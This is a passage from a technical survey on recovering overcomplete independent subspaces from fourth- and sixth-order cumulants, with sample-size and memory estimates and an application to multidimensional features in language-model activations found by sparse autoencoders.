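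The experiments use random quadratic forms with their trace removed, so that the forms aren't positive definite. Each data point is the share of 20 random problems in which the sum of squares has a unique representation. When the number of forms exceeds d by a constant, this share rises towards one as d grows. It is close to one at about d²/24 forms and close to zero at about d²/6. In numerical tests, a constructed family with as many as 46 forms in 30 variables also appears to have a unique representation. These results suggest that the d − 1 limit comes from the proof rather than the algorithm. The experiments don't test shifted forms from planes, whose eigenvalues are quite different from those of a random matrix.

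Taveira Blomenhofer compares this range with those of earlier polynomial-time algorithms for the same problem. The algorithm of Ge, Huang and Kakade handles on the order of √d forms, and that of Bafna, Hsieh, Kothari and Xu (2022) handles on the order of d/(log d)², which is about 17 for d = 768, ignoring constants. Both analyses cover random forms with high probability, which is a stronger kind of guarantee than one for an open set. But they assume full-rank forms, so neither applies to groups that occupy a few dimensions each.

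Covariance matrices can be used to avoid the difficult step. If the groups change only in activity across R or more conditions, the covariance matrices, with any fixed noise subtracted, span the space of the forms $h_g$ directly, without a semidefinite program, a shift or positive weights. The fourth and sixth cumulants from one condition are then enough to finish the calculation, as long as the forms satisfy no cubic relation. Taveira Blomenhofer checked by computer for 7 to 12 variables that a family of about (d+1)(d+2)/6 forms of rank one has no such relation, and proved that the same then holds for generic forms of any fixed rank. In 12 dimensions the combined method would recover 31 planes, whereas the eigenvalue method for covariance matrices alone stops at six. The combined method follows from the two results but has not been tested in simulations.

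| Method | Statistic | Group size | Number of groups with a guarantee | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOOBI | Fourth cumulant | L = 1 | R(R−1) ≤ d²(d²−1)/6, checked separately for each d | Sources with zero fourth cumulant; memory of order d⁴R² |
| BIRTH | Sixth cumulant | L = 1 | d(d+1)/2 | Sixth cumulants that are zero or differ in sign; slow to estimate |
| Semidefinite method | Reweighted covariances | L = 1 | (2−ε) d log d, for one random column at a time and large d | Recovery deteriorates near d²/4; early errors spread |
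| Subspace power method | Fourth cumulant | Any L | For L = 1, only true columns reach the maximum up to d(d−1)/2 | For L ≥ 2, extra subspaces can pass, as in five dimensions |
| Powers of forms | Fourth and sixth cumulants, with $f_0$ and $f_1$ for the shift | Any L, if cores are squares of quadratic forms | d − 1, on an open set | p = 1/2; in the sum model $f_0$ and $f_1$ are unknown |
| Covariances, then powers of forms | Covariances in at least R conditions, fourth and sixth cumulants | As above | 31 planes for d = 12, with exact statistics | Groups whose covariance changes shape between conditions |

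## Finding the number and the sizes of the groups

In real activations, the number of groups R and the dimension of each group are unknown, and the fitted directions aren't labeled by group. Ordinary ICA works well when the group dimensions sum to at most d, but the overcomplete case, where the sum exceeds d, needs a different method.

### Sorting components into groups

Independent subspace analysis recovers independent groups when A has full column rank. In 1998 Cardoso noticed that it is often enough to run ICA as if every coordinate were an independent source, then sort the resulting components into groups. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz proved sufficient conditions for this method to work in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*.

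They take a square invertible A and rescale x and s to have identity covariance, so the unmixing matrix W in y = Wx can be taken to be orthogonal. The correct W minimizes the sum of the entropies of the estimated groups, where the entropy H measures how spread out a continuous variable is. ICA minimizes the sum of the entropies of the single coordinates instead. The theorem states that, if an ICA minimum exists, reordering an ICA solution is enough to solve the group problem whenever the coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_L$ of each group satisfy

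$$H\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i^2\, H(u_i) \quad\text{for all weights with } \sum_i w_i^2 = 1 .$$

Each estimated coordinate is a weighted sum of source coordinates. The entropy power inequality guarantees that the inequality holds for independent variables, which covers weights spread over several groups. The condition covers weights within a group. The squares in each column of an orthogonal matrix add up to one, so summing over all coordinates shows that no W gives a smaller total than the true source coordinates do.

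A signal on a circle meets the condition with equality, because its projection has the same distribution in every direction. In two dimensions, it is enough that a quarter turn leaves the distribution unchanged. The direction of lowest entropy then has a perpendicular direction with the same entropy, and in the basis formed by these two directions the right-hand side equals that lowest entropy.

The condition can fail for seven equal clusters spaced evenly around a circle, as the days of the week might form. If the entropy is lowest along seven lines about 26 degrees apart, no two of these lines are perpendicular, so the condition fails in every basis. ICA might still find the plane, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A circle that switches on and off also causes a problem, because its coordinates are exactly zero with positive probability, which makes their entropy minus infinity. Adding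 a little noise removes this problem.

The theorem doesn't give a way to sort the components into groups. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues do this without knowing the group sizes in advance. They estimate the mutual information between every pair of components, use the estimates as edge weights in a graph, and cut the graph into clusters. They tested the method on ten groups (four of dimension two, three of dimension three, two of dimension four and one of dimension five) with 30,000 samples and 60 sensors. They present the recovered groups as pictures, without an error rate.

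They also warn that pairwise dependence can miss a group. For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent random signs and let $s_3 = s_1s_2$. Every pair is independent, so the graph has no edges and the method returns three groups of size one. But the cumulant $\kappa_{123} = 1$ is nonzero, so the three signs form a single group. They are also a counterexample to a proposition of Garrote-López and Stephenson, which states that cumulants vanish across the disconnected parts of a graph whose edges join dependent pairs. The proposition holds only if the parts are jointly independent.

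### When there are no components to sort

This approach needs a matrix W that separates the groups. In the running example of three planes in four dimensions, for a projection t · x to contain only the first group's signal, t must be perpendicular to the other two planes. Those two planes span the whole space, so t must be zero. The same is true for the other groups, so every nonzero projection mixes at least two groups, and there are no separate components whose mutual information could be estimated.

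A rank-one decomposition of the fourth cumulant still gives directions, although within a circle's plane they are arbitrary. One can sometimes sort them into groups by geometry. Suppose that all groups are planes, their cores have full rank, and they contribute independent pieces to the quadricovariance, which then has rank 3R. If we fit exactly 3R fourth powers, the matrices $vv^\top$ of the fitted directions must form a basis of the quadricovariance's range, so every fitted direction passes the quadric test. If only vectors in the groups' planes pass that test, each direction lies in one of the planes. Each plane then contains exactly three directions, because the 3R matrices are independent and at most three independent ones can come from the same plane.

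We can find the triples by checking whether a direction lies in the span of two others. Angles can also work when the planes are nearly perpendicular, because three different lines in one plane include at most one perpendicular pair. In a crowded space, angles may not separate the planes, because directions from different planes can be as close together as directions from the same plane.

The argument has two weak points. First, some planar cores need four real directions, and then no real fit with three directions per plane exists. Second, the quadric test can accept vectors that belong to no group. With three circles in four dimensions, nine fitted directions can split cleanly into three triples, with a perfect fit, and still give the rival planes instead of the true ones.

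### Vector space decomposition

An algebraic method avoids the need to fit directions. Garg, Kayal and Saha (2020) used it in *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* to decompose polynomials that are known exactly. Chandra, Kayal and colleagues (2023) extended it to noisy polynomials in *Learning Arithmetic Formulas in the Presence of Noise*.

The problem starts from two vector spaces U and V and a list of linear maps $B_1, \dots, B_m$ from U to V. The goal is to split U into $U_1, \dots, U_R$ and V into $V_1, \dots, V_R$ so that every map sends each $U_g$ into $V_g$. To find the split, solve the linear equations

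$$B_j D = E B_j \quad\text{for all } j,$$

where D is a map from U to itself and E a map from V to itself. The solutions (D, E) form the adjoint algebra. It always contains the maps that multiply each $U_g$ and $V_g$ by a number $\lambda_g$, which gives R free numbers. If there are no other solutions, the split is unique, the dimension of the solution space is R, and the eigenspaces of a random solution D are the spaces $U_g$.

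Take a line and a plane in three dimensions. Let U be the span of the quadratic forms $t_1^2$ (from the line) and $t_2^2,\ t_2t_3,\ t_3^2$ (from the plane). Let the maps be the three partial derivatives, so V is the span of $t_1, t_2, t_3$. Suppose U contains the square $(a \cdot t)^2$. Its derivatives are $2a_i\,(a\cdot t)$, so the equations require

$$\partial_i\, D(a \cdot t)^2 = 2a_i\, E(a \cdot t).$$

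The derivative of $D(a\cdot t)^2$ in any direction perpendicular to $a$ is therefore zero, so $D(a\cdot t)^2$ is a multiple of $(a\cdot t)^2$, and every square in $U$ is an eigenvector of $D$. The squares $t_2^2$, $t_3^2$, $(t_2+t_3)^2$ and $(t_2-t_3)^2$ lie in a three-dimensional space and any three of them are independent, so they share one eigenvalue. The form $t_1^2$ can have another. The solution space has dimension two, so there are two groups. The eigenspaces have dimensions one and three, and a group of size $L$ contributes $L(L+1)/2$ quadratic forms, so the groups have sizes one and two.

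Uniqueness depends on two conditions. The first, non-degeneracy, is that the spaces $V_g$ are independent. If they aren't, the relations between them force eigenvalues to be equal. With quadratic forms and the three planes in four dimensions, the relation (a, b, 0, 0) + (0, 0, a, b) = (a, b, a, b) makes all three eigenvalues equal, so the method returns one group. The second condition is that no $U_g$ splits further under the maps. For the core $w_1^4 + w_2^4$, the plane contributes only $t_1^2$ and $t_2^2$, which split, so the method correctly returns two independent sources.

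A core can also have too low a rank without splitting. For $w_1^3w_2$, the plane contributes $t_1^2$ and $t_1t_2$, and the equations have a two-dimensional solution space although there is only one group. The extra solution sends $t_1t_2$ to $t_1^2$ and $t_1^2$ to zero, so it adds no new eigenvalue. Counting distinct eigenvalues is therefore safer than using the dimension of the solution space.

### Making it work for overcomplete groups

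With quadratic forms, the groups' dimensions must add up to at most d, because V is then a space of vectors. Chandra and colleagues weaken this condition by raising the degree. With cubic forms in U and quadratic forms in V, the condition for generic planes becomes 3R ≤ d(d+1)/2, the same limit as for the rank of the quadricovariance.

If the sixth-order cores have full rank, the range of the sixth cumulant's d³ × d³ flattening is the space U spanned by the cubic forms in each group's variables. For the three circles in four dimensions, U has dimension 12 and V has dimension 9, so D and E have 225 entries in total and must satisfy 432 equations. By the argument above, with cubes in place of squares, the solution space has dimension three. Each eigenspace has dimension four, the dimension of the space of cubic forms in two variables, and the second derivatives of the forms in each eigenspace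 span one of the planes.

One can also stay at order four by using FOOBI's equations, which for planes have solutions M that share a hidden block structure. The matrices M serve as the maps from U to V, both of dimension 3R. If the planes account for all solutions, the adjoint algebra again has dimension R, and the eigenspaces are the blocks. Blocks of size one, three, six or ten correspond to groups of dimension one, two, three or four, respectively.

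If there are further solutions, the blocks merge. This happens with three planes in five dimensions, because of the unoccupied plane, and in four dimensions, where FOOBI's equations have 25 solutions instead of 15. In both cases the method returns a single block of size nine. No group with a full-rank core produces a block of that size, so the failure can be detected.

### What the guarantees cover

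Chandra and colleagues mainly apply their method to subspace clustering, where the data follow the union-of-subspaces model and U is the span of the powers $(a \cdot t)^m$ over all data points a. Each power belongs to one subspace, so the span splits into one part per subspace. In the sum model, the powers of the samples generally span all forms of degree m, so that span must be replaced with the range of a flattened cumulant of order 2m, as above. The requirement that each subspace contain enough points then becomes a requirement on the rank of each core.

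Their more general theorem does apply to sums, of the form $T_1 + \dots + T_R$ plus an error of size ε. The cumulant polynomial of x has this form, with one term per group. Bhargava, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning generalized depth-three arithmetic circuits in the non-degenerate case*, had treated such sums directly, with each term a polynomial in a few linear forms, but assumed exact access to the polynomial.

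With noise, the theorem bounds the error in each recovered term by ε times a polynomial in 1/σ and other quantities. Here σ is a lower bound on the smallest relevant singular values of the matrices that determine U, V and the adjoint algebra. If two groups' subspaces nearly overlap or a core is nearly degenerate, σ is small and the bound is too large to be useful.

Noise also affects the choice of D. A random solution has R eigenvalues, and with many groups some of them lie close together, so their eigenspaces are hard to tell apart. Products of solutions are also solutions, and Chandra and colleagues use this fact to find a D with wider gaps between its eigenvalues. In their initial experiments, this made the method more accurate than the known algorithms for ordinary tensor decomposition.

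The noisy algorithm takes the number of groups, R, as an input, and the clustering version also takes the dimensions of U and V. One has to estimate all three from singular values. For R, the linear system for (D, E) should have R singular values close to zero, followed by a clear jump. Without a jump, this method can't determine R from the data.

To find how often σ is reasonably large, Chandra and colleagues studied arbitrary subspaces and points after small random perturbations. Assuming two conjectures, they showed that for clustering with a fixed degree, the error is with high probability at most ε times a polynomial in d, L and the inverse of the perturbation size. The first conjecture is that the perturbed subspaces give robustly independent spaces of forms, as long as these spaces leave a constant fraction of the whole space free. The second is that the powers of enough perturbed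 points robustly span the forms on their subspace. Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues proved both in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (2024).

The first result carries over to sums because it concerns only subspaces, but the second concerns points and does not. Its counterpart for sums would be a lower bound on the singular values of each core, which perturbing the subspaces cannot provide. For example, the fourth-order core of a circle that is on half the time is zero wherever its plane lies. Bhaskara and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim about sums of cubes of quadratic forms. The sixth cumulant of Gaussian groups that switch on and off is such a sum, and a guarantee for these groups under small perturbations remains open.

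### Four errors and how to check for them

Most checks on a proposed grouping use the same least-squares fit. Once the subspaces are fixed, the cumulant of any order is linear in the cores, so least squares gives the best cores and a residual. Correct subspaces leave no residual at any order, apart from sampling error. The residual is informative only if the proposed groups don't span all symmetric tensors of that order.

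**Two groups merge** when two eigenvalues of D nearly coincide, or when the groups' strengths stay proportional across covariance conditions. The merger usually shows up in the rank of the core.

| Reported subspace | Dimension | Core rank at order four | Core rank at order six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One plane | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One group of three dimensions | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Two planes merged | 4 | 6 | 8 |
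| One group of four dimensions | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Inferring group sizes from the ranks assumes that each true group has a core of full rank. Two merged planes have the same fourth-order rank as one three-dimensional group, so one also needs the dimension of the subspace to tell them apart. If the rank is too low for the dimension, one can apply the vector space decomposition to that core alone. This separates two independent planes but generally leaves a single group with a degenerate core whole.

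The fourth cumulant can split one group into several. It does so for the earlier dependent pair, in which $s_2$ is a random sign when $s_1 = +1$ and zero otherwise, by giving two separate lines. We can detect the split by refitting the third cumulant, which contains the term $\tfrac32 t_1t_2^2$, whereas two separate lines can produce only $t_1^3$ and $t_2^3$. Merging the lines into a plane removes the residual. Merging pairs isn't always enough, since the three signs with $s_3 = s_1s_2$ leave the residual $6t_1t_2t_3$ until all three lines are merged. Odd cumulants vanish for symmetric signals, so order six is needed instead.

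The fourth cumulant can underestimate the size of a group. In the variant where $s_2$ is nonzero in only two thirds of the cases with $s_1 = +1$, the group's fourth cumulant is the same as that of a single source, and its core has the correct rank for a line. The third cumulant, which contains $t_1t_2^2$, and the sixth cumulant of $s_2$, which is −2/9, both leave residuals that involve $t_2$. Adding this direction to the group removes them.

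To detect a reported plane that no source occupies, one can leave out each reported subspace in turn and refit the fourth cumulant. In the five-dimensional example, the fit stays exact without the unoccupied plane, but leaving out any true plane produces a residual.

This check can't help when the whole set is wrong, as with the rival planes of the three circles in four dimensions. At order six, those planes leave a residual for any choice of cores, because the sixth powers of the six ratios α : β that define the true and rival planes are linearly independent.

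## Estimating how much data and memory are needed

The uniqueness theorems and most of the algorithms described so far assume exact tensors. Recovery from real activations also depends on how quickly the estimated cumulant approaches the exact one as the number of samples grows, and on whether the tensor fits in memory.

### Why the ten-source fan needs millions of samples

For the first section's fan of ten sources in two sensors, Xiao and colleagues get their lower bound of 60.3 million samples by comparing two fans that differ by half a spacing, or 9 degrees. If p and p′ are the densities of x under the two fans, their squared Hellinger distance is

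$$H^2 = \int \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{p'(x)}\right)^2 dx .$$

It is zero when the densities agree and two when they don't overlap. Here it is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. The rest of the argument applies to any estimator.

1. An estimator that errs by less than 4.5 degrees at least 75% of the time can tell the two fans apart. Choose the first fan if the estimate lies within 4.5 degrees of it, and otherwise the second. Whichever fan is the true one, the choice is wrong at most 25% of the time.
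2. Such a test can exist only if some event has a probability under the first fan that differs by at least 1/2 from its probability under the second. The event may depend on all n samples.
3. That difference is at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions of n samples, and the square of this distance is at most nH².

So nH² must be at least 1/4, which gives n ≥ 1/(4H²).

Xiao and colleagues also construct an estimator. At a fixed distance from the origin, the density of x varies with the polar angle ψ only through terms in cos 20(ψ − θ) and cos 40(ψ − θ), where θ is the rotation. The phase of the first term gives θ, but the term's amplitude changes sign with distance, so the estimator weights each sample to keep the contributions from cancelling. In simulations with three to five sources, it succeeded in 75% to 78% of trials at about n = 0.5/H². At the same ratio, ten sources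 would need about 120 million samples, far below the proven upper bound of 15 billion.

The low-order cumulants don't help because the sources are equally spaced. The cumulant of order k of t · x is proportional to a sum of kth powers of cosines, one for each source. A kth power of a cosine contains angular frequencies up to k, and adding q equally spaced copies cancels every frequency that isn't a multiple of 2q. Below order 2q, only the constant term remains. As q grows, each additional source multiplies the required number of samples by a factor that Xiao and colleagues bound between about 4.6 and 10.7. Their fits for 24 to 56 sources agree with the upper figure. For 56 sources, the lower bound on the number of samples is about 5.6 × 10⁵⁴.

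The paper is a preprint, and according to a note in it, ChatGPT assisted with the proofs and numerical checks. But the lower bound is short enough to check by hand, and two ways of computing H² for ten sources agree to more than twelve digits.

If the fan is unevenly spaced in a known way, we can estimate its rotation from the covariance matrix. Suppose x has variance 1.05 along one direction and 0.95 along the perpendicular one. The variance that Xiao and colleagues give for this kind of estimate implies that about 26,000 samples are enough to locate the fan to the same accuracy.

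More sensors don't remove the difficulty if ten sources have directions evenly spaced within one plane of a 768-dimensional space, because even an estimator that knew the values of all other sources would still have to solve the two-sensor problem. The joint fourth cumulant of the ten sources is a multiple of $|w|^4$, like that of a circle, so a fourth-order analysis would yield one two-dimensional group instead of ten independent sources. But directions in general position don't crowd into a plane like this, so the result doesn't imply that recovering them takes exponentially many samples.

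### How the lower bound depends on dimension

Anderson, Belkin and colleagues (2013) proved an earlier exponential bound in *The More, the Merrier*, starting from mixtures of Gaussians, where each sample comes from one of several clusters. They turned the mixture into a sum of independent sources by adding up a Poisson-distributed number of samples. The numbers of samples from the different clusters are then independent Poisson variables, so the total has the form As plus noise, where the columns of A are the cluster centres and s holds the counts. If the noise covariance is known, adding more Gaussian noise makes the noise nearly independent of the sources.

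For the lower bound, place k² random points in the d-dimensional unit cube. With high probability, two disjoint subsets of them are the centres of two mixtures of unit Gaussians whose densities differ by less than

$$e^{-C (k/\log k)^{1/d}}$$

when one integrates the absolute difference over the whole space. Gaussians are so smooth that one can fit the same function almost equally well using either half of the points as centres. Subtracting one fit from the other and moving the negative terms to the opposite side gives two valid mixtures. Anderson and colleagues sketch how to carry this over to sources with random unit columns. Their construction chooses the strengths of the sources, so it shows that some pairs of models are nearly indistinguishable, and not that a typical model is hard to estimate.

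For a million points (k = 1,000), the expression $(k/\log k)^{1/d}$ is about 12 in two dimensions, 1.6 in ten and 1.01 in 768. The constant C isn't specified and may depend on d, but adding sources barely changes the bound in high dimensions.

This agrees with their positive result that generic mixtures become easier to learn as the dimension rises. The difficulty depends on the smallest singular value of a matrix in which each column contains the products of two entries from the corresponding column of A. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of an arbitrary d × d(d−1)/2 matrix A makes this singular value exceed σ²/d⁷ with probability at least 1 − 2C′/d, for some constant C′. The required sample size is then polynomial in d. For d = 768, however, the guaranteed lower bound on the singular value is only about 6 × 10⁻²¹ σ².

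### A guarantee for finite samples

The positive result relies on an algorithm by Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, which they describe as the first polynomial-time algorithm for more sources than sensors with a finite-sample guarantee. It estimates the derivatives of order r (an even number) of the log characteristic function at two random points. Flattened, the two derivative tensors are

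$$M_u = B D_u B^\top, \qquad M_v = B D_v B^\top,$$

where the columns of B hold the products of r/2 entries of each column of A, and $D_u$ and $D_v$ are diagonal. If the columns of B are independent, the eigenvectors of $M_u M_v^{-1}$ (with a pseudo-inverse) are the columns of B, provided that the ratios of the diagonal entries are all different. At the origin, both derivatives equal the cumulant of order r, so every ratio is one. The ratios differ elsewhere because of cumulants above order r. The method can therefore use sources whose fourth cumulant is zero, but it requires each source to have a nonzero cumulant at some order between r and a limit k. In this notation, the number of samples that suffices is

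$$n \ge \left(\frac{k R\,(M_r + 2)}{\tau\, q\, \sigma_R(B)}\right)^{ck} \frac{\kappa(B)^6\, M_{2r}}{\Delta^6\, \varepsilon^2} .$$

Here ε is the allowed error, Δ is a lower bound on the size of those higher cumulants, and $M_r$ and $M_{2r}$ bound the moments of the sources. The matrix B enters through its smallest singular value $\sigma_R(B)$ and its condition number κ(B), the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The parameter τ ≤ 1 sets the typical size of the two random points, and the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − 20R²q. The constant c has no stated value.

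Halving the error only quadruples the sample size, but the number of sources appears inside a power of ck. For 10,000 symmetric one-dimensional sources, fourth derivatives and a success probability of 75%, q is at most 1/(80R²) and k is at least 7, since the first usable cumulant has order six. Even if c were 1, the first factor would exceed 10¹⁰⁵. The formula is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need fewer samples. *Max vs Min* (2014) assesses such polynomial algorithms more directly, calling them impractical even in moderately high dimension, and even when there are as many sensors as sources.

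The guarantee also covers the ten-source fan. This doesn't contradict the exponential bound, because with two sensors r and k must grow with the number of sources, and the polynomial's degree grows with them. A vector with two coordinates has only r/2 + 1 different products of r/2 entries, so ten independent columns of B require r ≥ 18. With 768 sensors, fourth derivatives are enough for up to 295,296 sources in general position.

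### Ten thousand circles in 768 dimensions

Neither set of bounds gives realistic data and memory requirements for groups, so the estimates below come from direct calculation. Suppose x is a sum of points on R = 10,000 circles of radius one, which lie in random planes of a 768-dimensional space. Each circle is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, and there is no other noise.

The circle in each plane contributes $\tfrac{3p}{8}(1-2p) \approx 0.0037$ to the fourth cumulant along any direction in that plane. About 100 circles are on at a time. Each adds 1 to the expected squared length of x, so the other circles contribute a variance of about 100/768 = 0.13 in every direction. This interference is a sum of many small terms, so it is close to Gaussian.

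For a Gaussian variable with variance v, the estimated fourth cumulant has a standard error of about $v^2\sqrt{24/n}$, which is $0.083/\sqrt{n}$ here. The circle's contribution therefore reaches five standard errors when

$$n = \left(\frac{5 \times 0.083}{0.0037}\right)^2 \approx 13{,}000 .$$

The circle is on in only about 130 of these samples, the number needed to rule out interference alone as the cause of the result. The circle's contribution also varies from sample to sample, which raises the standard error to about $0.149/\sqrt{n}$. Measuring the contribution to within a fifth of its value takes about 41,000 samples.

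| Circles | p | Variance from the others | Samples, Gaussian interference only | Samples, with the circle's own variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 13,000 | 41,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 120 | 61,000 |
| 98,432 | 0.01 | 1.28 | 120 million | 124 million |

The fourth column follows $n \approx 4{,}300\,R^4p^2/d^4$, so doubling the number of circles multiplies the data needed by sixteen. The formula underestimates the data needed for rare features. In the second row, 120 samples would include the circle only about 11% of the time, so the last column gives the realistic figure. The last row uses the number of planes at which the quadricovariance reaches its maximum rank.

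At order six, the same test needs about 11,000 samples for 10,000 circles, slightly fewer than at order four. But the number of samples needed grows as R⁶, reaching ten billion for 98,432 circles.

### Why unknown directions cost more

The calculation assumes that someone has proposed a direction to test. A search over all directions can find false signals that a single test wouldn't. For example, it can choose the direction of any one sample. A typical sample has length 10, so it alone adds 10⁴/n to the estimated fourth moment along its own direction, which exceeds 0.0037 until n reaches about 2.7 million. With fewer samples, a search for directions with a large fourth cumulant would return the directions of individual samples.

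Climbing towards a large cumulant from a random starting point is also difficult. A random unit vector's projection onto a given plane has an average squared length of 2/768, so the plane's contribution to the fourth cumulant in that direction is about 147,000 times smaller than its full value.

FOOBI and the subspace power method start from the range of the quadricovariance instead. This matrix acts on the space of symmetric 768 × 768 matrices, which has D = 295,296 dimensions, and sampling error affects all of them at once. For Gaussian interference, random matrix theory gives an error with eigenvalues up to about $4v^2\sqrt{D/n}$. The smaller eigenvalues of a circle's core are $\tfrac{p}{4}(1-2p) \approx 0.0025$. The error falls below this level at about

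$$n \approx 230 \text{ million},$$

which is roughly 18,000 times the number for a known direction. Since the pieces from different planes also overlap, some of the true eigenvalues are smaller than 0.0025, and the actual requirement is higher. Activation vectors for 230 million tokens take up about 0.7 terabytes in single precision, which is practical. At 98,432 circles, the same estimate is about two trillion vectors.

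These figures concern particular ways of searching. They don't exclude a better method that needs somewhere between 2.7 million and 230 million samples.

### Memory, and ways around it

A symmetric fourth-order tensor in 768 dimensions has

$$\binom{771}{4} \approx 14.6 \text{ billion}$$

distinct entries, or 58 gigabytes in single precision. At order six there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ entries, more than a petabyte. To compute eigenvectors of the quadricovariance, one would also need it as a matrix of size 295,296, which takes up about 350 gigabytes even without repeated rows and columns. FOOBI's linear system would be far larger still, at about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for 10,000 one-dimensional sources.

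Many algorithms don't need the whole tensor, only its product with vectors. For centred data, multiplying the fourth cumulant by a vector v along three of its indices gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot v)^3\, x_i \;-\; 3\,(v^\top \Sigma v)\,\Sigma v ,$$

where Σ is the sample covariance matrix. Each product takes about 2nd multiplications, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ for 230 million samples, and needs no storage beyond the samples and Σ. There is a similar formula at order six. The result is the same as with a stored tensor, so this saves memory but not data.

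The reweighted covariance matrices of Podosinnikova and colleagues also avoid the tensor. Each matrix has only 295,296 distinct entries, but each circle adds three dimensions to their span, so covering the span of 10,000 circles takes at least 30,000 matrices, or 35 gigabytes. The weights $e^{t \cdot x}$ can be very large for a few samples, which then dominate the average. Goyal and colleagues use $e^{iu \cdot x}$, which always has modulus one, but the derivatives they use have powers of the characteristic function in the denominator, which are small when u is long.

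### Projecting to fewer dimensions

The most direct way to save memory is to replace x with Px, where P is an m × 768 matrix. Each plane with basis $A_g$ becomes a plane with basis $PA_g$, and the core stays the same. The table gives the number of planes that each earlier bound allows after a generic projection.

| Dimensions m | Distinct entries | Single precision | Generic uniqueness | Rank of the quadricovariance |
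|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 14.6 billion | 58 GB | 9,503,362 | 98,432 |
| 246 | 156 million | 0.6 GB | 316,626 | 10,127 |
| 100 | 4.4 million | 18 MB | 21,794 | 1,683 |

In 100 dimensions, the exact tensor determines 10,000 generic planes, but methods based on the range of the quadricovariance can't find them. Those methods need at least 246 dimensions to pass the count of quadrics from the earlier section. At m = 246 there is almost no margin, so the pieces from different planes are nearly dependent, and small errors in the tensor cause large errors in the planes.

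Projection also increases the amount of data required. A random P with orthonormal rows leaves the interference variance at 0.13 in every direction but shrinks the squared radius of each circle to about m/768, so each circle's fourth cumulant falls by the square of this factor. With m = 246, testing a known direction takes about 1.2 million samples instead of 13,000. Projection raises the number of samples needed to estimate the quadricovariance only about tenfold, to 2.2 billion, because the matrix is also smaller. Memory falls by a factor of 93. Keeping the directions of largest variance instead of random ones works better only if the groups of interest lie mostly within those directions.

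The planes in the original space can be recovered from their projections using mixed cumulants, which combine one coordinate of x with three of Px. Once the projected planes $PA_g$ and their cores are known, these cumulants are linear in the unknown $A_g$, so in general least squares recovers the full planes. For m = 246 there are about 1.9 billion mixed cumulants, which take up 7.7 gigabytes and can be processed one coordinate of x at a time.

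## Applying the tests to language-model activations

The uniqueness theorems assume that an activation vector is a sum of independent, non-Gaussian groups that each occupy a few dimensions. Training doesn't force a language model's activations to have this form. The evidence is good for multidimensional features, reasonable for non-Gaussian sources and poor for independence.

### Features with several dimensions

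Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than d, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that don't reduce to single directions, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, wrapping around at the end of the week or year.

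*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) computed the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's layer 19 activations on prompts that differ mainly in the value of one concept. The activations for days formed a cycle, those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, and those for ages and temperatures also followed smooth shapes.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the single directions of an SAE with groups of directions that switch on together. For GPT-2 Small (d = 768), they trained 4,096 groups of width six on 300 million tokens, with 20 groups active per token. They then picked one group to detect a family such as weekdays, and its six numbers identified the particular member with 86.2% accuracy, against 68.9% for up to six directions from the best ordinary SAE.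 The grouped version reconstructed activations slightly less well. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's subspace from the activation vector lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other subspaces left it at 84.7% or higher.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that moving an activation around it changes the model's behaviour in steps, with seven stable regions, and that natural text doesn't fill the gaps between the days. Bhalla and colleagues had reported smooth changes between neighbouring days. The disagreement matters little for finding the plane, since seven evenly spaced points have the same fourth and sixth cumulants as the full circle, but it matters more for the argument from the whole distribution, which relied on rotational symmetry.

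The value of L is less certain. The clearest measurement, from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), is for the image model DINOv3, where the average learned block spans two to four dimensions even when it may use 16. For language models, the width of a learned group is a poor guide to L. When Dalili and Mahdavi planted one-dimensional features in synthetic data, the matching groups still had an effective rank of 4.2, while the groups for eight-dimensional features had 7.9. One of their GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons in separate regions of its six-dimensional code. This could be one large group or several smaller ones that the training objective had no reason to separate.

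### Dictionary sizes against the bounds

The published dictionaries are far too large for the groups to fit side by side, but they stay below the larger bounds.

| | GPT-2 Small (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Llama 3.1 8B (Bhalla and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions d | 768 | 4,096 |
| Dictionary | 4,096 groups of six | 32,768 or 65,536 directions |
| Total dimensions ÷ d | 32 | 8 or 16 |
| De Lathauwer's condition | 254 | 8,190 |
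| Rank of the quadricovariance | 14,061 | 8,390,656 |
| Covariances, with K ≥ R | 290,703 | 8,386,560 |
| Fourth cumulant, generic uniqueness | 3,104,928 | 2,867,507,712 |

The last four rows give the largest number of groups each bound allows for L = 6 in GPT-2 and L = 1 in Llama. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained dictionaries with twice as many columns, and the corresponding 8,192 groups of six would still be within the rank limit.

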